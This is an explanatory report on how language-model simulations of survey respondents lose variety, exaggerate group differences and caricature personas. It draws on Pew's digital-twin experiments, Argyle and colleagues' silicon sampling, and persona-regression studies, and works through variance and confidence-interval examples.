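# Homogenized, Caricatured and Flattened Responses in Language-Model Simulations of People

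## What is a simulated population, and how can it be distorted?

A simulated population is a set of answers that a language model produces while standing in for many different people. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a description of a retired farmer in Ohio and a survey question, it produces text that reads like the farmer's reply. The description is called a persona, and the simulated farmer is a simulated respondent. The answers of a few thousand simulated respondents resemble the data file of an opinion poll, and researchers call them a silicon sample or a synthetic sample. Researchers, polling firms and AI developers use these samples in place of people's answers, or as a trial run before asking people.

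A poll shows both average opinion and how much people disagree, including people with the same background. Silicon samples tend to lose part of this variety, and Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) describes this loss for American surveys. The loss takes several forms that are easy to confuse.

### How a simulated survey works

The researcher starts by choosing personas. A common method is to copy real people by writing one persona for each respondent to an existing survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) calls these copies "digital twins". Pew built between 3,398 and 6,700 twins for each of three waves of its own panel. It then applied survey weights, which make some respondents count more than others so that the sample matches the country's population.

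Each persona goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. The persona may take the form of a short first-person life story, an interview transcript in which the participant has already stated a party affiliation, or a plain instruction to answer as a person with certain attributes. The survey question follows, usually with its answer options. The survey firm Verasight randomizes whether the options run from "strongly approve" downwards or in reverse, as it does for its human respondents.

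The model answers by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that for one persona the model gives "approve" 60% and "disapprove" 40%. Ten runs of the same prompt will yield about six approvals. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, so this persona would approve all ten times. Two simulated respondents can therefore differ because their personas differ or because the software drew different tokens. If the personas list only a few attributes, many will be identical, and any disagreement among those must come from the draw.

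The last step is to count the answers. Researchers can tally multiple-choice answers directly, but they must first convert free text into the survey's categories, often with a second language model that picks the nearest option. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes another method, Semantic Similarity Rating, in which software compares the text with reference statements and converts the similarities into a distribution over a rating scale.

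Each of these steps involves a choice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines whether four of these choices affect the match with human data: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of sampling the scale. A fault in a silicon sample may therefore come from the model or from the procedure used to generate the sample.

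Simulated answers are attractive because they are cheap and fast, and few people complete real interviews. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will do so when a pollster calls or texts, and that Gallup has begun research on simulating respondents.

### *Out of One, Many* and algorithmic fidelity

The method's name and much of its appeal come from *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 article by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, a group of political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They studied GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and argued that it contained many biases, each tied to a kind of person, and that a suitable prompt could bring out the one that belonged to a given group. Most discussion of bias in such systems had treated it as a single slant of the whole model.

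"Out of One, Many" names the desired property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in a range of human subpopulations. It sets four criteria. First, readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. Second, they should be able to infer the persona from the answer. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Fourth, the answers together should show the same links between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. The paper sets no numerical threshold but calls for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

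Their procedure, silicon sampling, also deals with an obvious objection, that the people who write on the internet are no cross-section of any country. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The model's overall prediction for V mixes its predictions for each backstory, P(V | B), in whatever proportions the training text happened to have. Argyle and colleagues replaced those proportions with the ones in a representative survey:

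P(V) = sum over all B of P(V | B) × P(B in the survey)

This corrects the mix of people but not P(V | B), the range of answers the model gives for one kind of person. The authors said the method works only if the model gets that range right. The distortions in this report are mostly errors in P(V | B).

In one of three studies that tested the idea, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, once for each participant in an earlier human survey. The researchers then showed 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists to 2,873 people. These people thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party better than chance from both kinds of list, but were right more often with the human lists (59.5%) than with GPT-3's (52.2%).

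Another study used GPT-3 to predict presidential votes from up to ten facts about each respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For 2012, GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 39.1%, compared with the 40.4% of respondents who had voted for him. For Donald Trump, it gave 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% of respondents, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training data ended. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was at least 0.90 in all three years, but it was far weaker among pure independents, falling to 0.02 in 2020. According to the paper, political scientists also find this group hard to predict.

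The last study gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the answer to a twelfth. The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly each pair of questions was associated in the human data and in the simulated data. The two values differed by 0.026 on average.

This is better evidence than a list of matching averages. If the personas had fixed the answers too firmly, the simulated associations in the last study should have been consistently too strong, and they were not. The vote study is less informative on that point because the researchers counted every probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote when they computed the correlations. Twenty personas at 0.55 each would count as twenty Republicans, so the correlations can't be used to tell whether GPT-3 preserved the disagreement among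 similar people. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to match individuals, and they limited their conclusion to American politics and this one model. Researchers who study another topic or use a newer model have to establish fidelity again.

They did show why people would want to try. The word-list study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees.

### Emulation, estimation and two kinds of model

In the procedure above, called emulation, the model generates individual answers and the researcher counts them. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from estimation, in which the model gives the percentages directly. For estimation, the researcher names a group, provides the question and its options, and asks the model for whole percentages that sum to 100.

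Emulation produces simulated respondents, whose text can be read and whose answers can be cross-tabulated. Estimation produces one distribution per request, so separate estimates for Democrats, Republicans and independents may not add up to the estimate for the whole country. With digital twins they add up by construction, which is one reason Pew Research Center gives for using them. A model may also be good at one task and poor at the other, just as a person may know roughly how a town votes without being able to impersonate its residents. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that earlier studies seem to conflict partly because researchers have not distinguished between the two tasks.

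The kind of model also matters. A base model, such as GPT-3, has learned only to predict text. It continues the document that the prompt begins, so the researcher writes the start of an interview and stops where the participant should speak. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer, so the researcher can simply tell it to respond as a Republican. Nearly all commercial chatbots are post-trained, and one part of that training, preference fine-tuning on comparisons between answers, is a leading suspected cause of the loss of variety.

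### Two populations with the same average and the same variance

An invented example shows the distortions. A town has equal numbers of tenants and homeowners. A pollster asks 16 of each whether the town should stop permitting new flats, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The pollster then repeats the survey with simulated respondents. The table shows how many respondents chose each answer.

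| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human tenants | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Human owners | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| **All humans** | 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Simulated tenants | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Simulated owners | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| **All simulated** | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 |

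Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation: 1 in each human group and 0.5 in each simulated one. For any population divided into groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means

with each group counted in proportion to its size. Each human group mean lies half a point from the overall mean of 3, and half squared is 0.25, so the human total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The simulated group means lie a full point away, and the total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

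The simulated town matches the human town in overall mean, and the variance ratio for the whole sample (the simulated variance divided by the human variance) is exactly 1. A pollster who checked only these two figures would miss how the answers differ. Three of the 16 human tenants agree with the owners' side and choose 4, but no simulated tenant does. The number of people choosing the middle answer falls from ten in the human town to four in the simulation. Someone using the simulation to plan a compromise would wrongly conclude that almost nobody was open to one.

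Two errors have cancelled out in the total variance. The first is flattening, which is too little variance within a group, so that the group appears to hold one view. Here the within-group variance ratio is 0.25. The second is an exaggerated difference between groups. The gap between the means has grown from one point to two, and because the between-group variance depends on the square of the gap, it is four times as large as it should be. If either error occurred alone, the pollster would notice it, because the total variance in this example would be 0.5 with only flattening and 2 with only exaggeration. Homogenization is the wider term for lost variety, whether within groups or across the whole population.

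The same split shows how well a group label predicts a person's answer. Housing status accounts for 20% of the variance among the humans (0.25 of 1.25) and 80% in the simulation. This is over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer more strongly than the same attributes determine a real person's.

Variance suits only answers that have numerical values, but there are other measures. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the options, from 0 when everyone picks the same one to 1 when every option gets an equal share. Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into another, where movement is the share of respondents moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. Both measures can give different results for a whole population and for a group within it. Normalized entropy falls only from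 0.93 in the human town to 0.83 in the simulated one, but among tenants it falls from 0.84 to 0.46. The Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated towns is 0.25 steps, compared with 0.63 between human and simulated tenants. The differences are smaller for the whole town because the errors in the two groups partly offset each other when the groups are combined.

### Caricature and misportrayal

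A caricature exaggerates the traits that set a group apart. *CoMPosT* (2023) takes the idea from writing about drawn caricature, in which the artist exaggerates real features, such as a large nose, and the sitter stays recognizable. In a simulation, caricature is the degree to which the persona's distinguishing traits crowd out a meaningful response to the topic. The doubled gap between tenants and owners is similar, since it enlarges a real difference, but the term fits free text more closely. If a simulated tenant answers a question about bus fares with three paragraphs about landlords, that is caricature, even if the opinion on fares is plausible. Mentioning the rent in passing is not caricature, because a persona has to affect the answers to be useful.

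Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, define misportrayal as a portrayal of a group that is closer to what outsiders think of it than to what members think of themselves. In one example they quote, a model answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, and its response began with being unable to see the border. A sighted person imagining blindness may be more likely to say this than a blind person with a view on immigration.

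Suppose the pollster asks the town's owners to answer as they think a tenant would, and their guesses average 2. The simulated tenants also average 2, while the real tenants average 2.5, so the simulation matches the owners' idea of tenants better than it matches the tenants themselves. Here the simulation both misportrays and exaggerates, but misportrayal can occur without exaggeration. If owners wrongly believed tenants were indifferent and guessed 3, a simulation that also produced 3 would misportray the tenants while making the two groups look more alike than they are. The pollster could tell from the tenants' own answers that 3 was wrong, but would also need the owners' guesses to find out that the simulation matched the owners' view of tenants.

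## How much variety do simulated survey respondents lose?

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares human and simulated answers to nearly 300 survey questions. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones, even on some questions where the average simulated opinion was about right. Earlier studies had reported the same loss of variety, and some show how it affects the statistics that researchers compute from simulated data.

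### Pew Research Center's digital twins

Pew Research Center used the January, March and April 2026 waves of its American Trends Panel, a panel of randomly selected US adults. Its digital twins of panelists ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Besides demographics, each twin's profile included the panelist's past votes, household income and religious attendance, plus 71 variables from a 2025 survey of political attitudes that the same person had completed. Some of these variables covered concrete issues, such as cuts to Social Security. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 added short notes on what a social scientist might infer from the profile.

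Each twin answered the survey one question at a time, in the same language and order as its human counterpart, and the software added each answer to the prompt before the next question. Pew chose twins partly because two with similar profiles could still disagree, as two people might, although it said other researchers had generally found that models give more accurate totals when they estimate them directly. A lack of detail in the personas therefore can't explain the results.

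The simulated percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 12 points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. The average error was larger within each party, at 16 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats (including people who lean toward each party), so some errors must have cancelled out in the national figures.

Lost variety doesn't account for all of this error. Approval of President Trump was 46% among the twins, compared with 34% among the panel. Only 3% of twins said they had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of people, perhaps because the subject became prominent too late to appear much in the model's training text. A simulation could make mistakes like these and still show a realistic amount of disagreement.

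### Answers that no simulated respondent chose

Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer option that no simulated twin chose. No question in the human surveys had such an option. In the simulated surveys, 77% of questions had an option that fewer than 5% of respondents chose, compared with 27% in the human surveys.

Chance probably doesn't explain the empty categories. The smallest wave had 3,398 twins. If all of them were asked a question and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking a certain answer, the probability that none would pick it is 0.999^3,398, or about 3%. Even an answer that only one in a thousand real people choose should therefore nearly always turn up among the twins.

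Pew published the full distribution of answers for several questions, which is enough to roughly calculate the variance ratio. In the table, the options are scored 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order shown.

| Question and options | Humans (%) | Twins (%) | Human mean | Twin mean | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most, illegal in all | 23, 37, 28, 11 | 13, 49, 37, 0 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 0.50 |
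| Trouble falling asleep: every day, most days, some days, rarely, never | 6, 14, 36, 33, 10 | 0, 1, 77, 21, 0 | 3.27 | 3.20 | 0.17 |
| Hours of sleep: 4 or less, 5 to 6, 7 to 9, 10 or more | 5, 39, 54, 2 | 0, 69, 31, 0 | 2.53 | 2.31 | 0.55 |
| "Keeps his promises" describes Trump: very well, fairly well, not too well, not at all well | 16, 22, 21, 40 | 5, 48, 44, 3 | 2.86 | 2.45 | 0.33 |

On the first two questions, the means differ by less than a tenth of a step, but the twins' answers have only half the human variance on abortion and about a sixth on trouble falling asleep. The twins can be used to tell whether most Americans support legal abortion, but not how many voters would reject any compromise, because 11% of people want abortion to be illegal in all cases and no twin does. Pew chose these questions as illustrations, so the average loss across the survey may be smaller.

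Sometimes the twins' answers had the wrong average as well as too little variety. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of the twins said China, compared with 42% of people. Another 24% of people thought the two countries benefit equally, 19% were not sure and 10% thought the United States benefits more. In another set of questions, every twin said that China's influence in the world had been getting stronger, while 62% of people said so.

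Some of the missing variety may only be error in the human answers. People misread questions or click carelessly, which puts a few respondents into almost every category and could account for many of the answers that about 1% of people choose. Error is a much less plausible explanation for the 30% of people who said they have trouble falling asleep every day, most days or never. Almost no twins gave any of those answers.

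### The middle of the scale and the ends

Opus 4.6's twins usually avoided the ends of a scale. Between a tenth and a quarter of Americans say that phrases such as "honest" and "mentally sharp" describe Trump very well, but no twin said this of either phrase. On other questions, the twins' answers clustered towards one end. On nine of the 13 national issues in the survey, twins were at least as likely as people to choose the more extreme answer.

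Pew Research Center also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus, simulating the same 6,700 people. The average error was similar, at 13 points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for Opus, but GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of scales. In both simulations, nearly everyone was concerned about the price of gasoline, compared with 68% of real respondents. Most people simulated by GPT-5.1 were "very concerned" and most simulated by Opus were "somewhat concerned", while the real respondents who were concerned split evenly between the two answers.

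The same difference appeared among people who voted for Trump in 2024. Of these voters, 65% approved of him very strongly and 19% approved not so strongly. The figures were 88% and 9% for the GPT-5.1 twins, and 46% and 53% for the Opus twins. A reader who saw only the GPT-5.1 results would think almost all of Trump's voters were devoted to him, while one who saw only the Opus results would think about half had reservations.

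The choice of model therefore affects where the answers cluster, so a pollster can't restore the human distribution just by spreading out the simulated answers to every question. Doing so would improve Opus's results on Trump's character but worsen GPT-5.1's on gasoline. The variance of the whole sample can also mislead, as it did in the invented town, if a model pushes supporters to one end of a scale and opponents to the other.

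### Uncertainty and the "correct answer" effect

Simulated respondents also express less uncertainty than people. On opinion questions that offered "not sure", Pew Research Center found that people chose it 16% of the time and their simulated twins 4%, even though the twins had been told that not knowing about a topic was realistic. A poll of twins about an unfamiliar policy would overstate how many people have a view on it.

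The surveys also contained 13 questions of fact. On average, people answered about half of them correctly, and twins about 80%. When asked which right the First Amendment guarantees, 52% of people and 98% of twins picked freedom of the press. Twins that missed a question almost always answered that they were not sure and almost never chose a false answer, so a researcher could not use them to learn which false beliefs are common.

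In 2024, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu described an extreme loss of variety, which they called the "correct answer" effect. They had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, answer the questions from 14 psychology studies in a large replication project. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs. The questions in these six studies concerned political orientation, economic preferences, judgement and moral philosophy, where people disagree and there is usually no correct answer. In a follow-up, changing the demographic details in the prompt did not remove the effect.

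The term fits Pew's factual questions best, because the twins answered those correctly too often. For questions of opinion or habit, it is only an analogy. When asked about trouble falling asleep, 77% of the twins answered "some days", which is no more correct than "rarely" but is a safe guess about a stranger.

*Artificial Data, Real Insights* (2024) simulated a consumer survey with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using personas matched to human respondents on age, gender and product use. Some of the simulated answers had zero variance, so their correlations with the human data could not be computed. The two models' answers also resembled each other more than they resembled the human data, so agreement between two simulations is weak evidence that either is right.

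### Regression estimates and machine bias

Researchers had seen well before Pew's experiment that accurate averages can hide these problems. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They compared the ratings with those in the American National Election Studies for 2016 to 2020. Eckman (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Social Science*, quotes the paper as reporting that every simulated mean fell within one standard deviation of the human mean. This is a loose test, since the standard deviation on a 100-point scale can easily be 20 points or more. But on some questions the simulated ratings varied far less than the human ones.

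Bisbee and colleagues then used the simulated data as a political scientist would, in regressions that relate people's characteristics to their opinions. The simplest regression has the form

opinion = a + b × characteristic + remainder

where b is the difference in opinion that goes with a one-unit difference in the characteristic, and the remainder covers everything else about the person. If a simulation lost variety only in the remainder, it would still give the right b. The estimate would merely look too precise. But the simulated and human values of b often differed markedly, and in some cases one was positive and the other negative. A researcher could conclude that older people feel warmer towards a group when in fact they feel cooler, and have a small margin of error to support the mistake.

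Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's errors lean towards the opinions of the kinds of people who write most of its training text. They found a different pattern, for which they proposed the term "machine bias". *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) summarizes the finding as unpredictable errors and much less variance between subpopulations than in human data. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that the direction of the error changed from topic to topic.

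This makes the errors harder to correct. If a model were always five points too liberal, a pollster could measure the slant once and subtract it from later results. When the direction depends on the topic, a correction based on questions about religion may worsen results on immigration. Pew's twins made errors in both directions even within a single subject, overstating concern about the cost of healthcare and consumer goods but greatly understating concern about the price of electricity.

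*AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Boelaert and colleagues reported low variance between groups.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

A confidence interval expresses how far a survey's result may lie from the truth because the pollster questioned only some of the population. For the mean of a simple random sample, the usual 95% interval is

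mean ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. When simulated answers vary too little, s is too small. The width of the interval shrinks by the square root of the variance ratio, so the ratio of 0.17 for trouble falling asleep gives an interval 42% as wide as the one from human answers.

A second problem is that the formula assumes each respondent counted in n adds new information about the population, whereas more runs of the same model mostly add information about the model. As n grows, the interval shrinks around whatever average the model tends to produce, whether or not that average is right. With 3,398 respondents and no weighting, the formula gives the twins' 98% on trade with China a margin of about half a point, even though the human figure was 56 points away.

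Errors like this also affect the planning of human studies, one of the more cautious uses of a silicon sample. The number of people needed to estimate a mean with a given precision is proportional to the variance. A researcher who ran a simulated pilot with a variance ratio of 0.5 would recruit half as many people as the study needs. Researchers also often express differences between groups in standard deviations, which makes the differences look larger when the simulated variance is too small. In the invented town above, tenants and owners are one standard deviation apart in the human survey and four apart in the simulation.

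### Purchases, tastes and minority opinions

Most of these tests use well-known surveys, and models may have been trained on their published results. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, avoided this problem by using an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010. The experiment asked 52 people in their twenties to imagine shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. They said whether they would buy, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models then answered for profiles of the same people.

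The researchers compared the models with two simple predictors built from the human answers. One ignored the promotion and always gave the distribution of answers pooled over all 12 promotions. The other gave every shopper the human mean for the promotion, so its averages were perfect but its answers had no variety. For the number of packs, the average Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.641 packs for the pooled predictor and 2.665 for the one with no variety. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the pooled predictor, with a distance of 1.467, and two of the ten models did worse than the predictor with no variety. The model with the most accurate mean quantities, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had a distance of 1.810.

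The models lost much of the variation in how much people bought, including the unusually large and small purchases. A manufacturer relying on them would miss the heavy buyers, who may account for a good part of sales. In four models, every simulated shopper bought something under every promotion. The models did much better on brand choice, where the best one had a correlation of 0.957 with the human pattern across promotions and came close to the human distribution. However, the prompts made this easier by stating how each person's preferences divided among the three brands. Quantities were a somewhat hard test, because the promotions changed human behaviour only modestly, which made the pooled distribution difficult to beat.

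Simulations of cultural taste have a different fault. Researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to create 554,940 simulated respondents to the US Survey of Public Participation in the Arts. These respondents liked too many things, and the connections among their tastes were distorted. Excessive liking reduces variety because the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. The variance falls from 0.25 when half the population likes a genre to 0.09 when nine in ten do.

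Li and colleagues looked for minority opinions within narrow groups. They divided respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and put questions on abortion and unauthorized immigration to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options instead of collecting single answers, so the temperature setting could not affect the result. On abortion, one answer had more than 95% of the total in 40% of the human groups, compared with 80% of the groups for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, one answer had more than 95% in 30% of the human groups, compared with close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models.

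The human figures probably overstate how much real people agree, because the survey's 6,475 respondents averaged about 16 per group, and a group with only one member is unanimous by definition. The real loss of minority opinion is therefore likely to be greater than these percentages suggest. For the same reason, the mid-sized Llama model's 40% on abortion, which matches the human figure, is not evidence that the model had the right amount of variety.

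Newer models are not clearly better at simulating survey respondents overall. In October 2026 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 text-generating models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on a survey of Lithuanian employees. They scored each simulated sample on how well it matched the human distributions, the correlations between questions and several other properties. In five of ten product lines, the newest model scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. The newest model did not score higher by that much in any of the ten. Because the score combines several kinds of error, it doesn't isolate changes in variety. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

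### What simulations reproduce, and why it can coexist with lost variety

Simulations get some things right. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes early work in which the economist John Horton's simulated participants reproduced the general pattern of results in experiments on fairness, sharing money and preference for the status quo. It also describes a study of laptop buyers by Brand and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for more storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. Models have also predicted the treatment effects of survey experiments (the average change that a message or other intervention causes) about as well as human forecasters, according to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's summary of the literature.

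National averages can be close too, especially on familiar questions. Verasight, which sells access to human panels and so has an interest in the outcome, found that a synthetic poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day.

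None of these successes requires the right amount of variety. An average can be correct even if the answers above and below it are missing. A treatment effect is the difference between two averages, so an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out. A correlation across conditions only measures whether the simulated averages rise and fall with the human ones. In the noodle experiment, the predictor that gave every shopper the mean number of packs had no error in its averages and a correlation of exactly 1 with the human pattern.

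Models can also reproduce whole distributions well if they give probabilities instead of single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two methods using four models on the US General Social Survey. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave one answer per person, and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave a probability for every option. A divergence of 0 means the two distributions are identical. Questions from the World Values Survey showed the same pattern, although the probabilities still tied people's answers too closely to their demographics.

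Part of the reason may be that averaging the model's probabilities keeps the share it assigns to the less likely answer, whereas collecting single answers loses that share if the model always gives the likelier one, as it does at a temperature of zero.

Whether lost variety matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a discount raises noodle sales by an average of one pack per shopper, every shopper may have bought one more, or a tenth of them may have bought ten more and the rest no more. The average treatment effect is the same, but a shop that limits each customer to three packs would sell far fewer in the second case.

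## Are simulated people too predictable?

A silicon sample can have nearly the right total variance and still lack most of the differences between similar people. In the invented town, housing status explained 20% of the variance among residents but 80% in the simulation, although the total variance was the same. Researchers have found over-determination on a similar scale in simulations of real surveys.

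### One simulated respondent for each real one

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès measured over-determination by pairing every simulated respondent with a real one. They drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built each persona from 31 of the person's recorded answers. These answers covered the person's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and ratings of 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. As each persona, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about trust, politics, immigration, religion and other subjects. Each question had its own prompt, which did not include the model's earlier answers.

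The researchers used the same kind of regression to predict the people's answers and each model's answers from the 31 attributes. They tested the predictions only on respondents they had left out when fitting the regression. The result is R², the share of the variance that the persona predicts. Because the models' answers varied less overall than people's, the researchers also put the predicted part on a common scale:

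persona-explained variance = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers)

On this scale, 1 is the total variance of people's answers to the same question.

| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
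| R² (share of own variance) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |

Each row is averaged separately, so dividing one row's value by another's does not give exactly the average R². For example, 0.617 divided by 0.872 is 0.71, slightly more than Gemini's average R².

The persona explains about a fifth of the variance in people's answers. The rest comes from everything the persona leaves out, including personal history, passing moods and mistakes in answering. Gemini's answers have 87% as much total variance as people's answers, but only 32% as much of the variance that the persona doesn't explain. For GPT-5-mini, the figure for this unexplained variance is 18%.

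On life satisfaction, for example, Gemini's answers had 90% of the human variance, but the persona predicted 92% of that variance, mostly through how people felt about their household income. The leftover variance was 0.072, compared with 0.776 among people. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied 1.8 times as much as people's, and the part explained by the persona was larger than the whole human variance. A pollster who looked only at total variance would conclude that Gemini had produced too much disagreement on trust. They would miss that the excess was between personas, and that people with the same persona disagreed too little.

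On all 15 questions, the persona's attributes predicted a larger share of the variance in the models' answers than in people's answers. A more flexible regression, which let the attributes interact, gave almost the same ratios between the models' shares and people's.

### Running the prompt again

The table probably understates how much the persona determines Gemini's answers. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at a temperature of zero, which removes almost all randomness, and the prompts for any one question differed only in the persona. Nearly all the variance in Gemini's answers to a question must therefore come from the persona, including the part that the regression could not predict.

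GPT-5-mini's answers could vary more because its temperature is fixed at 1. To measure this variation, the researchers asked 1,000 of its personas the 15 questions three times. Two runs of the same prompt gave the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the variance between runs averaged 0.098 on the human scale.

If the model reproduced P(V | B), the distribution of answers among people who share a persona, its answers would vary across repeated runs about as much as those people's answers do. The variance between runs would then be about 0.8, but it was only 12% of the human variance that the persona leaves unexplained. More runs would estimate GPT-5-mini's usual answer for a persona more precisely, but they would not recover the missing variation among people.

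A higher temperature would add variance, but partly of the wrong kind. Most people give much the same answer if a pollster asks again a week later, but a simulated respondent whose individuality came from random draws would keep changing its answer.

### Which details determine the answer

Country also mattered relatively less for the models' answers than for people's, and personal values relatively more. Country accounted for 32% of the variance that the persona explained in people's answers, but 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. Personal values accounted for 37% in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's.

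The models gave most weight to the values closest in meaning to the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance of equal treatment explained 0.230 of GPT-5-mini's variance on the human scale, compared with 0.013 among people. Many people who value equal treatment oppose redistribution, but GPT-5-mini's answers mostly didn't reflect this. The prompts may have strengthened this effect because they always listed the values just before the question. Suchecki and Florès did not test another order.

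They did test removing the most influential details, the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. The variance explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230, which confirms that the model had been using those attributes. The total variance also fell by 30%, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%.

In a faithful simulation, removing details from the personas should move variance from the explained part to the unexplained part and keep the total the same, because people disagree just as much when a pollster knows less about them. GPT-5-mini instead gave more uniform answers. A researcher who has only short personas could therefore mistake a lack of information for agreement among people.

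### Close to the average, far from the person

Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of only 0.28 between Gemini's answers and those of the matched people, and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression on people's answers, which used the same 31 attributes, reached 0.44. The predictability of simulated answers might be a strength if they matched the right individuals more closely.

The simulated answers matched the average answer for people with the same attributes more closely than people's own answers did. The researchers estimated this average from the human regression. Its correlation with the simulated answers was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for people's own answers. A model can therefore rank groups fairly well by their opinions while having little information about any one person.

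Predictable responses can be defended when the goal is to predict each person's answer. The persona contains no information about how that person differs from others who fit it, so the average is a sensible guess. But a silicon sample is also supposed to include people whose answers are unusual.

The defence also explains only part of the result. If the models had given the human average for each persona, their total variance would have been about 0.19, but it was several times that. The part of the models' variance that follows the human pattern equals the total variance multiplied by the squared correlation with the human average. Calculating this for each question from the published figures and then averaging gives roughly 0.32 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini. So about half of the variance that the persona explains in the models consists of differences that people with those attributes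 do not show.

### Could measurement noise explain the gap?

Human answers contain errors that make people look less predictable than their opinions are. If a person hesitates between two options and picks one at random, no persona could predict the choice. Psychologists describe this noise using reliability, the share of the variance in answers that reflects something stable. Dividing R² by reliability estimates how well the persona would predict answers if they contained no noise.

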